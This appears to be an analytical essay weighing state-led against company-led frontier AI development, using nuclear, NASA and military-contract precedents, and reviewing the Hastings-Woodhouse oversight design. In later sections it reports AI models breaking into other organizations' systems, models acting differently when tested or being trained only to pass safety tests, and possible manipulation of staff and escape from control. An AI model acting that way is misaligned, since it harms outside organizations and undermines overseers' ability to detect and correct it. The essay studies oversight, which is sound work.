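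METR got much wider access for its next assessment, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the July models posed a low risk but had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside group found Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown.

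The federal government mostly left the companies to manage themselves. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

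The companies have shown that they can stop dangerous work and will sometimes let outside reviewers publish criticism. But each company decides when and for how long to stop, and how much the reviewers may reveal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead.

### The case for state control

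Supporters of state control can argue that it would end the commercial race. In September, Amodei himself wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer got ahead. A single project could set one standard without losing customers to a careless rival. Boeing feared losing customers to Airbus when it rushed the 737 MAX.

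The state could also protect the models better than companies can. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without repeating the training. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a research organization, that companies may need their own government's help to stop a determined foreign government from stealing weights. The Manhattan Project only partly supports this argument, because it apparently kept its secrets from Germany but lost them to the Soviet Union through Klaus Fuchs. The government could also help guard the companies' data centers without taking over their research.

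The strongest safety argument for a government-led project is that one authority could halt all the work at once, as Energy Secretary Steven Chu halted work on the most troubled parts of the Hanford waste plant. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the criticism that the industry could stop the work itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none does so alone because it would fall behind. Agreements between competitors can also break the law, so Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need the government's support.

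A government can, however, impose a halt without owning the facility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a privately owned reactor by acting on its license. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it might be good to start with domestic regulation, before any international agreement. The need for a common halt is therefore a better argument for binding rules than for a government laboratory.

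### The case against state control

A government may be just as reluctant to stop as a company. Political leaders who fear losing a race to an enemy may accept much greater risks than a company that stands to lose money. After OpenAI's September pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot," according to Condon. Truman reasoned similarly in 1950, when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against his scientific advisers' recommendation.

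That rivalry already affects the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes a full stop partly because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. Governments, unlike companies, can sign treaties to get out of the race. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that same September to share information about AI dangers, much as Washington and Moscow agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963. State control would therefore make a race between countries more direct, but it would also put the people who could negotiate an end to it in charge.

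Critics also expect secrecy to shut out reviewers such as METR, just as the Energy Department has withheld reports from the board that reviews its safety. Company secrecy is already a serious obstacle, as METR found in its second assessment of Anthropic. But METR was able to reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence and say which of its conclusions depended on that evidence. In a classified project, the subject of the missing evidence might be secret, and a reviewer who disclosed that subject could go to prison.

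A government project would also inspect itself. The Atomic Energy Commission did so, and it kept its worst accident estimates from the public for years. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and cites the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors can be firm because they work for a regulator and the bank is private. If the president ran the AI project, its inspectors and managers would ultimately have the same boss. Congress could reduce the problem by giving another agency power over the project, which is how the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency were able to raid the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant.

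The remaining objection is that researchers would lose the press and the job market as means of pressure. Amodei says that many candidates chose Anthropic because of a specific responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an interest in presenting his company as a good influence. But the mechanism is plausible, and it depends on competing employers and on practices that recruits can see. A secret monopoly would have neither, and its staff would be much like Leo Szilard, whose petition against using the atomic bomb could reach the president only through the Army.

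### Protests over military work

AI company staff have used this pressure in disputes over military contracts. Google's staff learned about Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage, from internal mailing lists, and the news site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. After their protest, Google gave up the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025.

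Later protests were less successful. In February 2019 a group of Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headsets for soldiers. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, arguing that Microsoft should not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

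In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at its rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own managers to insist on the same limits. OpenAI still reached an agreement with the department, then added clearer limits on domestic surveillance after criticism. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal in March.

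Speaking out has therefore only sometimes changed company policy. Google's managers gave way over a small contract they could easily do without, while Microsoft's, who wanted the Army as a customer, did not. Few people resigned in any of these disputes, but managers knew that many more could.

Classification would affect each kind of protest differently:

| Means of pressure | Example from a company | In a classified project |
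|---|---|---|
| Petition to managers | Google staff on Project Maven, 2018 | Lawful, but only people who know about the work can judge it |
| Open letter | Google and OpenAI staff, 2026 | Lawful only if it reveals no secrets; officials may review it first |
| Resignation with public reasons | Kalinowski, 2026 | Staff can leave, but may be unable to explain why |
| Telling a journalist | Project Maven, 2018 | A crime if the information is classified |
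| Choosing another employer | Anthropic's recruits | Ineffective if the project has no competitor |

Petitions would survive better than other forms of dissent, especially on matters the public already knows about, as with the 1954 Los Alamos petition over Oppenheimer's clearance. The protest against Maven depended on thousands of people learning about a contract that most of them did not work on, which compartmentalization is meant to prevent. A cleared engineer who objected to a secret use of AI might find only a dozen colleagues who were allowed to discuss it. Classifying a project's military applications but leaving its research open would preserve more of this pressure from employees, although those who knew most about the applications would still be unable to speak.

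### If few people are left to object

Automated research could weaken dissent even in an open project, because fewer people would see what was happening. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who learns of a hazard has an independent 5 percent chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 92 percent if 50 people know (1 − 0.95^50), but 40 percent if only ten do. In practice, people influence one another, as they did on the telephone call before the Challenger launch. A small group is also easier for a manager to choose, watch and replace.

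Refusals to work would also have less effect. Thousands of engineers can halt a project by stopping work, but a project that depends on AI agents could continue without most of its staff. The Los Alamos petitioners of 1954 were safe partly because the laboratory needed them.

AI systems might take over part of the role of dissenting staff by reporting dangers that people miss, as OpenAI's monitors already do. However, a project's managers would decide how to train the monitors, what behavior they flag and who receives the alerts. An engineer can call a member of Congress against a manager's wishes, but few governments would build an AI system that could do the same. A company could also replace its critics with AI, but the danger would be greater under a state monopoly because no competing laboratory would employ people who could recognize the problem from outside.

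### The Hastings-Woodhouse design

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to reduce the risks if the government centralizes AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. The design draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and on existing government institutions.

Under the design, technical teams would report to the project's leaders, auditors and risk analysts at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and each time they increased "effective compute" by a set factor. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The companies' safety frameworks have set the factor at two, four or six. If a project increased effective compute 64-fold, a factor of two would trigger six reports and a factor of six would trigger two.

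Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency channel modeled on CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, around 1959, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But the messages could still be wrong. In August 1964, CRITIC messages warned of a North Vietnamese attack on American destroyers, and President Johnson ordered air strikes. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night of the reported attack salvaging damaged boats. A fast channel for AI warnings would need somebody with the time and skill to check them.

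In the project Hastings-Woodhouse describes, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would have to justify the halt, possibly within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the staff's power to halt runs, but thinks the approval rule would limit the damage. NASA is the closest precedent, because it told the investigators of the Columbia accident that any employee could stop an operation, but its engineers had not even been able to get a photograph of the damaged wing. Toyota's assembly lines, where workers can pull a cord to stop production, are more encouraging, but a supervisor there can see the fault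 and usually fix it quickly.

The design also requires formal checkpoints before training, after the first stage of training, before staff use a model and before it gets access to new systems. At each one, technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to continue. If they could not, the project would stop. This would remove the burden that Thiokol's engineers faced when NASA's managers expected them to prove that a launch was dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses are likely, because nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for much more capable models.

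A civilian board of technical experts would judge these cases. Congress would give it legal power to approve or refuse the largest training runs and the use of new models in research. Decisions that would be hard to reverse would need a supermajority. The board would rule only on technical safety and leave diplomacy and strategy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has expert members but can only advise, and its authority on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can make binding rules.

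Both institutions have proved vulnerable to presidents. The Safety Board has only one member left because presidents did not fill its seats, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. The weapons sites keep working while the Safety Board lacks a quorum, but an AI project that needed the proposed board's approval would have to stop if that board lacked one. A president would then have a strong reason to appoint members quickly, and an equally strong reason to choose members who would approve the project's requests.

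Hastings-Woodhouse suggests assigning internal audit to a special inspector general with technical staff, like the one Congress created to oversee reconstruction in Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand documents and take complaints from whistleblowers, but the president can remove them. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the legally required notice.

A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Such estimates can be biased. Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Keeping the analysts apart from the managers, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, should reduce this bias, but it would not give the analysts the data they need. NASA had test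 results and flight records, whereas an AI catastrophe has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about how likely one is.

A dissent channel in a government-led AI project would have to resolve complaints as well as pass them on. The State Department's channel mainly lets staff tell leaders that they disagree. In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats used it to oppose Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go." Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A colleague can present the objection so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal.

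That process can be slow. In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used it to argue that the reactors should not run until their owner had shown they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his argument, then rejected his appeal in September 2014, and the plant ran throughout. Peck may have been wrong, but more than a year is too long for a dispute about an AI model that its developers may replace within months. The design's pause rules would help because an employee could stop a training run before the dispute was settled.

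Hastings-Woodhouse also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger," which is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether a danger exists. The proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The proposal would also need an exception to clearance rules, because an agency could otherwise revoke the whistleblower's clearance.

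The design includes separate rules for automated research. The board would set firm limits on what AI systems may do without people, and oversight would increase as the systems sped up the work. For this to work, the board would need to understand research that AI systems may be doing faster than its members can read about it.

### How AI differs from bombs and rockets

The designers of nuclear plants and submarines broadly agreed on what they had to prevent, such as flooding, and physicists at Los Alamos could measure how close a plutonium core was to a chain reaction. AI developers have no comparable measurement. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behavior, but training may simply have taught the models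 to pass them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and reviewers to publish much more of their evidence so that outside scientists can judge it and the industry can agree on standards. Secrecy in a government-led project would make this harder. Cotra notes that competing companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents. Colleagues in a single project could share their methods directly, which would be an advantage. But everyone writing the standards would then work for that project, and outsiders who could be harmed would have no part in writing them.

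An AI failure can also go unnoticed for months, whereas engineers at Windscale noticed their reactor fire after two days. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting records to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

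Digital records make some AI failures easier to investigate because investigators can replay them, which was impossible with a shuttle's booster joint. The records help only if investigators recognize bad behavior when they see it. Unlike a rocket, a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may know they are being tested more often than the company believes.

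AI researchers also use the models they build in their work, including to check those models. Anthropic used its model Claude to review the 9.2 million records flagged by its first search, more than people could read, and included Claude's review of the risk assessment in its risk report. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This help is valuable, but a model may share the faults of the models it checks.

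Staff can encounter dangers long before the public does. In July 2026 OpenAI let a limited number of employees use a model built for long tasks, then withdrew it after they saw kinds of failure its tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Los Alamos could lock a plutonium core in a vault between experiments, but an AI laboratory that locks up its best models also takes away its researchers' main tool. When OpenAI restricted its models that summer, some safety research had to wait along with other work until staff could move it to more secure systems.
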